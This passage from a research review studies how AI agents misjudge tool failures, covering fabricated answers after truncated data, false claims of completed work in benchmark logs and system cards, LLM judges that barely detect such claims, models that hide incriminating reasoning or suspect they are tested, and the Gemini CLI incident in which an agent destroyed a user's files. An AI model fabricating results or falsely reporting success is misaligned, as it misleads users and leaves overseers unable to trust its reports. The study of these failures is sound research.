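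The main evidence comes from the 609 runs in which a truncation or malformed-data fault fired. In 554 of these (91%), the agent repeated the affected call at most once, and it fabricated an answer in 27.8% of those 554 runs. Long series of retries therefore cannot explain most of the false answers.

Some agents may well have spotted the problem and dealt with it without repeating the call, since many of the 554 runs ended with a correct answer or an honest report. Repeating the call would not have helped, because both faults persist and the tool would have returned degraded data again. An agent that understood this would have had good reason to try a different tool.

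The researchers also found that agents fabricated in 7.0% of runs in which they retried a visibly failing call three or more times, compared with 20.7% when they retried it once or not at all. But truncated data never produce a visible failure, so all the truncation runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. In the runs with denied permissions or login errors, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however many times the agents retried.

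Two further experiments support the explanation better. In one, the researchers removed the written reasoning that the agents produce before each action. The share of correct answers stayed the same, but fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, and from 38% to 52% for truncated data. Reasoning alone could not have helped if the transcript contained no sign of the truncation, so either some results looked incomplete on closer inspection, or the reasoning led agents to run a further check that exposed it.

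In the other experiment, the researchers added an instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% when permission was denied, but went from 38% to 40% when data was truncated, where an agent that mistakes half a table for the whole table doesn't know there is missing data to report.

To reduce fabrication, Kaynar and colleagues added a second model and a set of programs that check the answer against the tool outputs. The fabrication rate fell from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for truncated data. The revenue figure of 32,000 would pass such a check because it agrees with the rows the tool returned.

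### An "ok" status on unusable data

A tool failure can be visible even without an error message, when the tool reports success but returns data that is plainly useless. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested how a model handles this in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional company systems, such as a request for the balance of a particular bank account. Only a tool could supply the answer, the software forced the model to call it, and every call returned the same unusable result.

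In two of the eight failure types, the tool returned the status "error". In the other six, it returned the status "ok" but no usable value. For example, the bank tool might return "ok" with the balance "#Zx!!".

The main analysis used Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 688 questions within the tool's declared purpose. A larger model from the same family graded the responses. It counted a response as dishonest if the response asserted a value that the tool's result could not support, or declined with a false excuse such as an invented company policy. When prompted to base its answer on the tool's value, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest responses 14.1% of the time, and nearly all of these were fabrications.

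None of the responses was dishonest when the status was "error". When it was "ok", the rate depended on what the tool returned:

- 45.3% when a redaction label replaced the value
- 23.3% when the value was corrupted
- 18.6% when the information was out of date or unavailable
- 14.0% when the required field was missing
- 8.1% when the result was empty
- 3.5% when the result broke off before the value

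Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model fabricates because it has to infer a failure that is not stated in its input. But the input usually did contain evidence of the failure, such as a nonsense string in place of the balance, so most of these cases are visible divergences. Outdated values that look current may be an exception. Averaged over the six failure types with an "ok" status, the model responded dishonestly in about 19% of cases. This is one of the few direct measurements of how often a model passes over a visible sign of failure.

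The figure includes both invented amounts and answers such as "The current balance is #Zx!!" A model that repeats a nonsense string fails to report a problem, but it doesn't give the user a believable false balance.

Truncation had the lowest rate among the "ok" failures in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, but the highest fabrication rate in RetryRealistic. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in what the agent could see. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, the text broke off before the one value the model needed, so its absence was obvious. In RetryRealistic, the remaining rows could be mistaken for a complete table.

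The model was never dishonest after an "error" status, but this may not hold in longer tasks. Here it had one tool, one question and nothing else to build an answer from. RetryRealistic's agents had files, databases and earlier results, and they fabricated in 6% to 15% of the runs with an error message.

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9% by requiring the model to write, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked. This should help most when the failure is visible, since a model that mistakes a partial table for a complete one would presumably write "OK".

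### Whether agents notice

The previous two studies judged final answers. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) examined how the agent reacted directly after the fault. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks, such as managing files or booking travel, across 1,920 runs in total. The "loud" faults were timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters, which all produced an error message. The "quiet" fault kept the format of a correct result but altered its content, for example by changing a number by 20% to 60% or dropping an item from a list.

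Another language model read the tool call, its result and the agent's next message, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It judged that agents had done so in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault and 58.8% of runs with a quiet one. Agents also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable cases where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% does not show that they detected more than half of the altered values.

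Agents nonetheless reported problems about twice as often with altered values as with correct ones. This suggests that agents could detect some of the quiet faults, perhaps because the new value conflicted with the task or an earlier result. The comparison is approximate because the altered values typically came at the second step, while the clean runs were judged at their midpoint.

The models with an extended reasoning phase noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often than their counterparts without one, but they changed their next action 10.4 points more often, so they may sometimes have dealt with a problem without mentioning it. This could explain the apparent conflict with RetryRealistic, where written reasoning reduced fabrication. Recovery did not differ between the two groups. Prompting agents to check each result had no effect on how often they noticed problems.

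### The same fault, hidden or visible

In the experiments above, the tools mostly failed when the agent tried to read something. In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) made writes fail, almost exactly as in the invoice example. They used *τ-bench*, the predecessor of the customer-service benchmark described earlier. An agent at a simulated airline desk tries to change a reservation, and the tool returns "success" but leaves the reservation unchanged.

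The same fault can leave this divergence visible or hidden, depending on when the agent looks up the reservation. If it does so before telling the customer that the flight has changed, the transcript already contains the contradicting record when the agent makes its claim. The divergence is hidden at that point if the agent looks up the reservation only afterwards or never.

He and colleagues therefore record when an observation contradicting a false claim enters the transcript and when the agent first uses the affected fact. An observation counts as a contradiction only if it concerns the same item as the claim and, combined with what the agent already knows, is enough to refute it. For example, a product catalogue does not refute a wrong option in a customer's order until the agent knows which product variant the customer ordered.

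The experiments covered five agent configurations and four kinds of fault in 1,191 runs. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and an observation contradicted it. The observation came before the agent first used that information in 17 of these runs, and only afterwards in the other 27. It would therefore be wrong to say that the agent ignored contrary evidence in all 44.

A test of token confidence would need to divide the runs in the same way, because only in the 17 runs could the contradicting observation have lowered confidence by the time the agent first used the fact.

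### Actions that worked but returned an error

The reverse mistake is to believe that an action failed when it succeeded. This can happen when a request takes effect on a server but the reply is lost or comes too late. The agent receives a timeout error and tries again. If the action was a payment or a message, it happens twice.

Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, used a small simulator to study "non-atomic" tool calls, whose responses do not reliably show what happened in the environment. In one task, the agent creates a customer record, activates it and sends exactly one welcome message. In the other, it enters an invoice and marks it as recorded. The simulator injected delayed updates, partly completed actions, conflicts with other users and timeouts after successful actions, each at three frequencies.

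With the ordinary retry method, 20% to 72% of the customer runs and 32% to 76% of the invoice runs had duplicate effects, and the share rose as faults became more frequent. When the software checked the environment before allowing a retry, the share fell to between 0% and 20% in both tasks.

The same timeout message can appear whether the action succeeded or failed, so the agent cannot detect such a divergence from the transcript, even though the transcript contains an error. The timeout is a sign that the outcome is uncertain, but an agent that always treats it as a failure will sometimes be wrong.

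These figures are weak evidence of how often a model would draw the wrong conclusion by itself, because the prompt for the ordinary method told the agent to retry without checking. The study also used only one small model and 25 runs per condition. It does show that a run can count as successful even when the agent made errors along the way. At the highest fault level, 96% of the ordinary invoice runs met the study's definition of success, yet 76% had duplicate effects.

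### A world that changes after the agent has looked

A belief can also become false without any faulty tool. An agent may read the price of a flight correctly, and then the price changes. Hui, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 227 tasks for *STT-Arena* in which the environment changes while the agent is working. For example, a delivery route may close, or a ticket may stop being the cheapest. Some tasks become impossible, and the agent must recognise this and tell the user.

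The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. Four models were also tested on a version without the changes, and all four did better on it.

Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and describe three recurring errors:

- The agent continues with its old plan and repeats similar calls instead of checking the current state.
- It notices a failure but misjudges the cause, for instance by treating a regulatory restriction as a technical fault.
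- It adapts its plan but does not check whether the result meets the requirements.

An agent can't detect a change in the environment until a tool call fails or returns something unexpected. In the paper's example of the first error, the agent keeps retrying a blocked route, overlooking a sign of the change that is already visible.

The paper does not report how often the three errors occur, and its success rate, like those of other benchmarks that grade whole runs, does not measure false beliefs. Training a small model on example runs edited to remove these errors raised its success rate from 10.57% to 25.11%, but training on unedited runs also raised it to 23.10%.

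### A history that does not match the world

Varying a tool's message separately from the environment allows a direct comparison between false success messages and false error messages. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, using AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications such as email. They stopped an agent just after it wrote to a database. They then kept the tool's success message or replaced it with a failure message, and independently kept the write or removed it. A model took over from each of the four resulting situations and tried to finish the task.

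The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5:

| Message in the transcript | Write missing from the database | Write present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

The models did better when the message was true. They scored 17 percentage points lower with the false success message, which corresponds to the unsaved edit, than with a true failure message. They scored 10 points lower with the false failure message, which corresponds to the lost reply, than with a true success message. Pakhomov and colleagues repeated the experiment with six more models, and the pattern was statistically clear in six of all eight models at their stricter threshold. Part of the effect may come from the wording, because the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed, while the success message was whatever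 the application normally returned.

In many runs, the models evidently discovered that a success message was false. After a success message, they sent the same request again in 53% of runs when the write was missing, compared with 10% when it was present. Both groups started from identical transcripts, so the difference must come from what the models observed after taking over. After a false failure message, duplicates appeared again. When the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it a second time in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true success message.

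A second experiment concerned systems that shorten or tidy an agent's history during a long task. It used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, where each square has one correct entry. The researchers froze 319 runs in which the agent had entered a wrong value, edited the history in different ways, and then had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue the task. They scored the next two or three squares that were still empty or wrong.

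With the original history, the models got 50% of these squares right. One edited history showed the agent entering the correct value while the grid still contained the wrong one. This hidden divergence lowered the score to 44%. Another version kept the original error in the history and added a note that identified it and gave the correct value. The score rose to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length with no useful content.

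Most of the benefit came from having the correct value. In a separate set of runs, a note that pointed out the error without giving a replacement had no clear effect. It is also unclear why the falsified history did harm. More of the loss fell on the other squares than on the one the history showed as finished, so skipping that square does not fully explain it. The experiment does show that a history containing the right answer can leave an agent worse off when it falsely presents the work as done.

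Pakhomov and colleagues also looked at how often such mismatches arise without intervention. In their 75 original AppWorld runs, all 72 writes reported as successful had taken effect, so the only false success messages in that experiment were those the researchers introduced. In AgentCE-Bench, the agents declared 1,074 of 1,350 original runs finished, and 393 of those runs' grids contained a wrong value that the tool had confirmed as entered. The confirmation was accurate because the tool had stored what the agent submitted, but the agent wrongly believed that the value was correct.

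## Logged runs and incidents in which agents reported work that was not done

In the experiments with failing tools, researchers decided when an agent would receive a false message. Researchers can use logs of ordinary runs to measure how often agents wrongly claim success without this interference. The causes are probably different in these runs, because benchmark tools seldom return a false "ok". Pakhomov and colleagues found none in their unaltered AppWorld runs. An agent that wrongly claims success in these runs has more likely skipped a necessary action, taken the wrong one or overlooked an error.

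### False success at a simulated service desk

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The runs came from the public leaderboard of *τ²-Bench*, the simulated customer-service desk. The benchmark's program had graded 8,146 of them as successes and 1,730 as failures.

Advani sorted the failed runs by searching each agent's closing message for two sets of phrases. The first set contains claims of completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contains admissions, questions and hand-offs, such as "I cannot", "shall I proceed" and offers to transfer the customer to a human. A run counts as a false success if its closing message matches only the first set, an honest failure if it matches only the second, and ambiguous if it matches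 both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False success (share of failures) | Honest failure (share of failures) | Ambiguous (share of failures) | False success (share of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% | 0.4% |

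To check the labels from the phrase search, a human read 200 of the failed runs, half labelled false success and half honest failure, and classified each one before seeing its label. The human's classification matched the label in 91.5% of the runs. Most disagreements were over messages that mixed claims with hedges.

The share of success claims that are false is more useful to a customer. If all 8,146 successful runs also ended with a claim of success, the 616 false claims would be about 7% of the total.

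False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures, 30% to 35% of the two Claude models' failures, and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. A model that rarely fails can have a high percentage and still mislead few customers.

The rate in telecom may be low because the customer can check the agent's work. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can see the database, but in telecom the customer can check the mock phone and report that it still has no signal. That report puts the divergence in the transcript before the agent writes its closing message. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of this kind and has just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ from the others in many ways, including what an honest failure usually looks like.

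### What the label leaves open

Advani's false success label applies when a run fails and the agent's message contains a phrase that claims completion. It doesn't check whether the claimed action took place. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a ticket that can't be cancelled under the airline's rules. The agent cancels it anyway and writes, "Your reservation has been cancelled." Because the run fails and the message contains "has been", it is labelled a false success, even though the agent was right about the database and its only mistake was about the rules.

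The human check probably did not remove such cases, because it was about how the closing message presented the outcome, and the disagreements that the paper describes were all about wording. In the 616 runs, therefore, the agent sounded finished when the task had failed, and an unknown share of these runs involved a false belief about the environment state.

Runs that pass can also contain false statements. Advani cites a study by Cao and colleagues that found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on the benchmark's predecessor. Some of these violations were fabricated communications.

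### Agents that record their own verdict

Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday applications, where labeling the runs doesn't require searching for phrases. At the end of a run, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, and the benchmark's tests independently check what changed in the applications. The published runs used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, so the results are for an earlier generation of models.

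Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a verdict. These runs come from two of the four agent designs in the data. Across all runs of those two designs, agents recorded "success" 2,014 times, so about 71% of their success reports were false.

Advani left out the other two designs because they recorded "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they recorded any verdict. A verdict that never varies is not evidence of what the agent believes. If a model itself wrote "success" each time, the word's token probability would probably be close to 1 whether or not the task had succeeded.

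Runs that ended in false success typically contained many calls that only read data, such as repeated requests for a list of payments, followed by the claim of completion. When a task required a change, the missing call to make it is a visible sign of failure. But some AppWorld tasks only require looking up information, so a run without any changes can be correct. False success made up 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made 23 calls on average, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

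### Why language-model judges miss it

Companies often monitor agents by having a second language model read each run and judge whether the agent completed the task. Advani tested five such judges on about 95 false successes and 105 real successes from *τ²-Bench*. Each judge answered yes or no and gave a confidence, from which Advani computed a failure score. The table gives the AUROC of that score for telling false successes from real ones.

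| Judge | Whole run | Closing message removed | All of the agent's prose removed | Whole run plus task specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | not tested |

Most of these values are close to what guessing would give, and none exceeds 0.64. Asking the judges to use a checklist or review the run turn by turn did not help either. With about a hundred runs in each group, differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. None of the five judges is a current frontier model, and newer models may do better.

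Advani argues that confident closing language misleads the judges. When scoring failed runs, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 gave failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower if the agent had ended by claiming success than if it had admitted failure. In a small but more direct test, Advani had GPT-4o rewrite the closing messages of runs where the agent had admitted failure so that they claimed success, leaving the tool calls unchanged. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

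The agent's wording explains only part of the judges' errors. Removing the closing message raised the five judges' average AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.56. When the judges saw only the customer's requests and the tool calls and results, they were still close to guessing. Giving them the task specification, which lists the actions the agent was supposed to take, did not help much. A careful reader could have compared that list with the calls in the transcript, so much of what the judges missed was visible in their input.

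The AppWorld test of judges is harder to interpret because all 200 runs were failures. Half had a recorded "success" and half a recorded "fail", and the judges had to say whether the task was completed. A perfect judge would answer no with full confidence every time and score an AUROC of 0.5, so the best result, 0.54, doesn't show that judges miss false success there.

Simple statistical detectors did much better than the judges on *τ²-Bench*. Advani trained them on how often words and word pairs occur in runs whose outcome was known. On tasks absent from the training data, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83. Reviewing the 10% of runs with the highest scores would catch 72% of the false successes with the detector and 13% with the best judge, although half of the detector's alarms would be false. The detector's AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline runs and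 tested it on retail runs, or the reverse.

Part of this advantage might come from the labels, since Advani selected the false successes by their wording and the real successes only by their grade. But a detector trained without the closing message did almost as well as one trained on that message alone (0.92 against 0.93, with the same tasks allowed in training and testing), so false successes in this benchmark evidently differ from real ones earlier in the transcript too. These differences can be indirect. For example, a detector may learn that a certain kind of request often goes wrong, which raises its AUROC without showing whether a particular refund went through.

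### Rates in developers' own tests

Companies that build frontier models test them for false reporting and publish results in system cards, which describe a new model's safety. One of two relevant tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses coding tasks and counts final messages that misrepresent the work, for example by falsely reporting that an action is complete, that the agent has verified a result or that work is continuing in the background. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol sent such messages four times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

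The other test gives the model a question that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It measures how often the final message doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra.

These ratios suggest a large improvement from one model to the next, but they do not measure how often users receive false reports. OpenAI chose the coding tasks because they tend to provoke dishonest behaviour. It also ran both tests without the standard instructions it uses in its products to discourage such behaviour.

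Digital Applied (2026) gives second-hand figures for Anthropic's models, taken from the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a test of how honestly models summarise their coding work, 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The older model's rate is so high that the test, like OpenAI's, probably concentrates on cases where honesty is difficult.

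Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), both models expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were in a test. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that suspects it is being tested might report its work more carefully, so a low rate of false reports in a test may not carry over to ordinary use.

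The companies call these results deception or dishonesty, but a mismatch between what an agent reported and what it did does not show why the report was wrong. An agent that wrongly believed it had run the tests could write the same sentence as one that knew it had not.

### False belief, carelessness and dishonesty

A false report of finished work comes from a false belief if the agent believed the work was done. It is careless if the agent wrote the usual closing sentence without checking, and dishonest if the agent had registered that the work was not done. The closing message can be identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence from the run of what the agent believed.

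Advani inspected cases in which Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely reported success. In its reasoning before answering, the model tended to argue that the requested action should have succeeded, without checking the environment. It then told the customer that the work was complete. This evidence covers only one model, but if the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer, the model carelessly formed a false belief that the work was done.

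According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the system card, Anthropic documented recurring failures in 886 internal sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Such guesses are hard to classify as false beliefs, because the agent may have believed only weakly that the work was done and erred by reporting it too firmly.

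There is also some evidence of dishonesty. The blog dave-engineer.pages.dev (2025) discusses a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in which the model left something out of its answer and appears to have recognised the omission as deception. If so, the model did not hold the false belief that its answer implied.

Written reasoning may become less useful for making these distinctions. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. Most of this evidence comes from tests with explicit instructions to evade monitoring. Still, reasoning with no admission that work is undone is weaker evidence of an honest mistake than it used to be.

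An agent's next action can be more informative. An agent that believes a folder exists will try to use it, and one that mistakes half a table for the whole will base its calculations on that half, as in the silent ingestion that Kaynar and colleagues describe. A closing message is the least informative place to look because no action follows it.

The cause also affects whether token confidence could detect the false report. If a tool wrongly returned "ok", there is nothing to detect. But if the agent never made the necessary call, or saw an error and concealed it, the evidence is in the transcript, and the agent's token probabilities might drop when it reports success. They might equally stay high, because "Your refund has been processed" is a common way to end a customer-service conversation. No token probabilities are public for the runs and incidents described here, so it is not known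 whether they dropped.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Gemini CLI, a Google agent that carries out requests by running commands on the user's computer, apparently destroyed a user's files because of a false belief. The user, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta, described the incident online under the name anuraag2601 in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. The published reports all appear to depend on his account, and according to Slashdot, Google did not answer a request for comment from Mashable.

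According to Red Hot Cyber, Gupta wanted to rename a folder and reorganise his files. Gemini ran a command to create a new folder. The command failed for an unknown reason, but Gemini continued as if the folder existed and began moving the files into it.

Windows did not stop these moves with an error. When the destination is not an existing folder, Windows treats the last part of the path as a new name for the file. The first file therefore received the name that the folder should have had. The next file received the same name and replaced the first one, and so on. With three invented files and a folder called "archive", the agent's belief and the environment state would have separated as follows:

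| Command | Belief implied by the agent's actions | Environment state |
|---|---|---|
| Create the folder "archive" | The folder exists | There is no such folder |
| Move notes.txt to "archive" | The folder contains notes.txt | notes.txt is now a file called "archive" |
| Move plan.txt to "archive" | The folder contains both files | plan.txt is now called "archive", and the contents of notes.txt are gone |
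| Move draft.txt to "archive" | The folder contains all three files | draft.txt is now called "archive", and only its contents survive |

In Gupta's case, too, only the last file survived. Gemini searched for the others several times, did not find them, and finally told him that it had lost his data. The AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* page, which describes the whole episode as reported or alleged, adds that attempts to revert the changes also reportedly failed.

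In its final message, Gemini wrote that the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently" and that it had then run the move commands, "which I misinterpreted as successful". This is weak evidence that Gemini had held a false belief, because it wrote the message after the searches had failed, as a plausible account of the commands in its transcript. The word "likely" suggests that even then its account of what had happened to the folder was a guess.

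The move commands are better evidence because they make sense only if the folder exists, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent had a reason to destroy the files. Carelessness clearly contributed, since the agent did not check for the folder, but its actions after that consistently relied on a folder that did not exist.

It is unclear whether the divergence was hidden or visible when the first file moved. If the command to create the folder returned nothing unusual, as Gemini's explanation suggests, the divergence was hidden and token confidence could not have revealed it. If the command returned an error message, the agent overlooked a visible sign. Either way, listing the parent folder before the first move would have shown that the new folder was missing, while all the files were still intact.

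## Token probabilities compared with the outcome of whole runs

Nobody outside Google can check whether the commands that overwrote Gupta's files had low token probabilities. For models that expose these probabilities, researchers can record them over hundreds of benchmark runs and test whether they are lower in failed runs than in successful ones. Each run contains many actions, so researchers first have to combine its probabilities into a single score.

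### From many turns to one score

The usual rules take the first turn's score, the last, the lowest or the mean. In these two invented runs, the choice decides which run looks safer:

| Run | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | First | Mean | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Failed | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

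Only the first-turn rule puts the successful run ahead.

Each rule for combining turn scores depends on an assumption about where errors occur. Taking the lowest score makes sense if one bad step ruins a run, but a long run has more chances of containing a low score, even when nothing goes wrong. The mean can hide a single low score. If one turn scores 0.50 and nineteen routine lookups score 0.98, the mean is still 0.96. Some researchers weight the turns by position, so that in a run of ten turns the weights fall from 10 to 1, or rise from 1 to 10.

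The general formula of Oh and colleagues calculates a run's uncertainty as a sum over its turns. The maximum uncertainty of any single turn can't exceed this sum, and a weighted average over the turns can't exceed the maximum. Both the maximum and the weighted average are therefore lower bounds on the action part of the total, and either can rank two runs differently than the sum does.

### Five models on four sets of tasks

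Bouchard and Chauhan tested how much these choices matter on the airline, retail and telecom tasks of *τ²-Bench* and 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a tool-calling benchmark. Five models attempted every task: gpt-4o-mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. In the main run of each task, the model always chose the most probable token, and the benchmark graded the run as a success or a failure.

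The results for one model, gpt-4o-mini, show the problem. All the AUROC values below come from the same per-turn score, the geometric mean of the action's token probabilities:

| Rule | BFCL-v4 | Airline | Telecom | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Lowest turn | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| Last turn | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

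The lowest-turn rule is the best of the four in retail and the worst in telecom. If an operator uses it to set aside the least confident runs, the remaining runs succeed more often in retail, but less often in telecom, than if the operator had set runs aside at random.

AUROC varied most for Qwen3.5-9B on the telecom tasks. When each turn was scored by the plain product of its token probabilities, the mean over turns had an AUROC of 0.725 and the first turn had 0.228. The product is lower for longer messages. Replacing it with the geometric mean, still averaged over turns, lowered the AUROC from 0.725 to 0.34, so the higher figure may have largely reflected the length of the agent's messages.

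Three per-turn scores, four rules, five models and four task sets give 240 AUROC values. Of these, 91 were below 0.5, but about 120 would be if every score were worthless, so the count alone doesn't show that token confidence tends to be higher in failed runs. Better evidence is that 21 values had 95% intervals entirely below 0.5, where chance would produce about six. However, the 240 values are not independent, because many are computed from the same runs. Telecom accounts for 15 of the 21 and airline for 5, and 10 of the 21 come from combinations with at least twenty successes and twenty failures.

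One of the most extreme inversions was an AUROC of 0.17, for Qwen2.5-7B on the airline tasks with the geometric mean averaged over turns. It comes from 50 runs, only 10 of which succeeded. Bouchard and Chauhan do not identify a cause.

Some results were favourable. On BFCL-v4, entropy-based confidence reached 0.65 to 0.71 for gpt-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and MiniMax-M3 when each run was scored by the mean or the lowest value across its turns. A score this good could help decide which runs a person should review first.

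It is hard to know in advance which rule to use. Picking the best token score and rule for each of the fifteen combinations of model and *τ²-Bench* domain, after seeing the results, gives an average AUROC of 0.62. Using the single best score and rule for all fifteen gives an average of 0.53.

Counting turns, on the assumption that shorter runs succeed more often, does better than either. Bouchard and Chauhan's fifteen values for this count average 0.66. A turn count doesn't measure uncertainty, but it sets a minimum that a confidence score should beat. It reaches 0.81 for Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, because successful runs took 17 turns on average and failed ones 25. The count isn't reliable everywhere, though, and scored only 0.40 for gpt-4o-mini on telecom. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that the value of a baseline based on position in the run reversed between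 tasks.

### Confidence that rises in failing runs

Oh and colleagues obtained similar figures with larger models. They averaged uncertainty over the run and used it to predict failure on two *τ²-Bench* domains:

| Model and domain | Success rate | AUROC, negative log-probability | AUROC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, retail | 51% | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 52% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Kimi-K2.5, retail | 45% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
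| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 97% | 0.65 | 0.66 |

The highest values, in the last row, are the least certain because Kimi-K2.5 hardly ever failed in telecom. The correlation between token uncertainty and failure was statistically significant only for GPT-4.1 in telecom.

In telecom, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than towards the end of successful ones. An agent that settles on a wrong course can evidently write its remaining actions with growing token confidence.

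*AlphaDiana* (2026) describes a related pattern in Qwen and Gemma models working on hard mathematics and science questions. Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether the final answer was right or wrong, and some long incorrect runs had low entropy on average. This fits the earlier argument that a tool result can make the model's next words more predictable without making its answer true. It doesn't test that argument directly, because a wrong answer to a mathematics question can come from bad reasoning about a correct tool result.

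Part of the weakness may come from which tokens researchers count. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) compared 250 successful and 250 failed runs of a coding agent. The difference in entropy between successes and failures had opposite signs in the reasoning and in the action that followed. Pooling the two kinds of tokens can therefore cancel out the signal in each. Bouchard and Chauhan avoided this by scoring only actions, but this meant they could not have found a signal in the reasoning.

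### Carrying uncertainty forward

Averages and minimums treat the turns as separate, although an early mistake can invalidate every later step that depends on it. Two methods from 2025 try to account for this.

SAUP, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*, starts from the idea that doubt matters more in some situations than in others. It multiplies each step's uncertainty by a weight that depends on the agent's situation, then combines the steps as a root mean square:

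U(run) = √[(1/N) × sum over steps of (weight × uncertainty)²]

Squaring makes large values count for more. With equal weights of 1, step uncertainties of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.23 but a root mean square of 0.30.

In UProp, Duan and colleagues instead divide the uncertainty of a decision into two parts. One comes from the decision itself, such as which of two flights to book, and the other is inherited from earlier steps, such as doubt about whether the agent searched for the right date. They argue that looking at each decision alone misses the inherited part.

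Bouchard and Chauhan did not test UProp, but they built several scores inspired by SAUP. They took the negative mean log-probability of each action as its uncertainty. To weight these uncertainties, they converted the texts into vectors and measured how far the conversation had moved from the original task and how far the tool's or customer's reply was from the action. Other versions gave later steps more weight or used a statistical model to sort steps into three levels of drift.

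None of this helped. Over the fifteen *τ²-Bench* combinations, the scores averaged between 0.426 and 0.434, and a version with equal weights averaged 0.426. Bouchard and Chauhan don't count this as evidence against SAUP itself. Their data didn't have the separate records of thoughts, actions and observations that the original method is designed to use, or the labels describing the agent's situation that its learned version needs.

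Even a faithful version could not detect the unsaved edit, since it too works from the transcript alone.

### Learning from the shape of the run

Another approach uses past runs to determine which patterns in the token probabilities matter. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, compared this approach with a simple average. They ran three open coding models on InterCode, a set of interactive tasks in which an agent works in a Bash command line, queries an SQL database or writes Python functions. After removing invalid cases, they had 200 Bash, 1,014 SQL and 971 Python tasks, each limited to ten turns.

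The simple score, called calibrated log-probability, averages the probabilities of all the tokens the agent wrote, reasoning included, but leaves out a final "submit". A formula with two fitted numbers, *a* and *b*, then converts this average *z* into a probability of success:

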